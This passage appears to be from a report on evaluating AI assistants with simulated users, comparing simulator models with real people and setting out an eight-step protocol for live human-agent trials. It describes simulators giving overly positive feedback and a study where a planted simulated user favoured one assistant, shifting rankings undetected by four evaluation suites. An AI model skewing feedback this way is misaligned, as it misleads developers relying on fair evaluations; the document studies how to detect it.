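| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, but it was still well below the 92.7 for people. In general, the simulated users were too cooperative and too alike. They supplied all their details at the start and rarely pushed back when the assistant made a mistake, which made the assistant's task easier than it would be with real customers. Their feedback was also too positive. GPT-5.1 overrated the assistant's human-likeness by 55% of the rating scale.

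The best simulator depends on what it is used for. Of the three, GPT-4o wrote the least like a person, but the assistant's success rates with it were closest to those with people, and the error was only slightly larger than the error between groups of people. GPT-4o may be a better choice than DeepSeek-V3.1 for a developer who only wants to know how often an assistant succeeds, although the margins of error overlap. It would be a poor choice for studying how customers express frustration. The similarity scores compare averages over all users, so a simulator that gave every customer the same average personality could still score well.

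Newer models may do better, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models didn't reliably simulate users more faithfully. Developers therefore can't assume that the problem will go away as models improve.

Existing checks miss some faults in simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested the checks by adding known defects to simulated users. One simulated user gave more favourable feedback to one selected assistant. This changed the assistants' scores and ranking, but all four evaluation suites in the study failed to detect it. A simulator that is equally generous to every assistant leaves their ranking unchanged. Evaluators should therefore compare simulated and real users separately for each assistant, not only on average.

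### A protocol for live trials

A team using any kind of stand-in eventually needs to compare it with real partners. The following procedure draws on the Overcooked trials, and the team could adapt it to driving by linking several people's simulators.

1. Before the trial, write down the main measure, the smallest difference that would matter, and the rules for excluding participants. Freeze the agents and the proxy, and record the proxy's score with each agent as a prediction.

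2. Recruit people who resemble the eventual users and whose play is not in any training data. Include beginners, and enough people from each important group to report its results separately.

3. Let each person practise, then play with every agent in random order. Zhang and colleagues did this with 73 people and six methods. They also drew each agent at random from eight training runs of its method, so that one lucky run couldn't decide the result.

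4. Include games with another person and games with the proxy, through the same interface and without telling participants which partner they have. The games with another person give a human baseline. If people score or behave differently with the proxy, it is not yet a good stand-in.

5. Work out how many people the trial needs. Suppose the difference between a person's scores with two agents has a standard deviation of 40 points. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 10 points, or half a soup, the trial needs about (2.8 × 40 ÷ 10)² ≈ 125 people. With 36 people, roughly the number in each of Zhang and colleagues' two kitchens, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 19 points.

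6. Record more than the score. Liang and colleagues point out that people can make up for a bad partner by doing the work themselves, so ask whether the agent was frustrating, got in the way or adapted. Measure how much of the work each player did, and let some pairs play several games to see whether people learn to work with the agent or to take advantage of it.

7. Run scripted tests for rare behaviour as well. Knott and colleagues found that differences between people made small live trials very noisy, and even a large trial may never include a partner who walks away in the middle of a game.

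8. Analyse the results by person. Report the failures and the spread of scores along with the average, then compare each agent's result with the proxy's prediction. If the proxy predicted 150 points for one agent and 125 for another, but people earned 120 and 130, it would have picked the wrong agent. Repeat the trial whenever developers have trained new agents against the proxy, because its earlier agreement with people may no longer hold.
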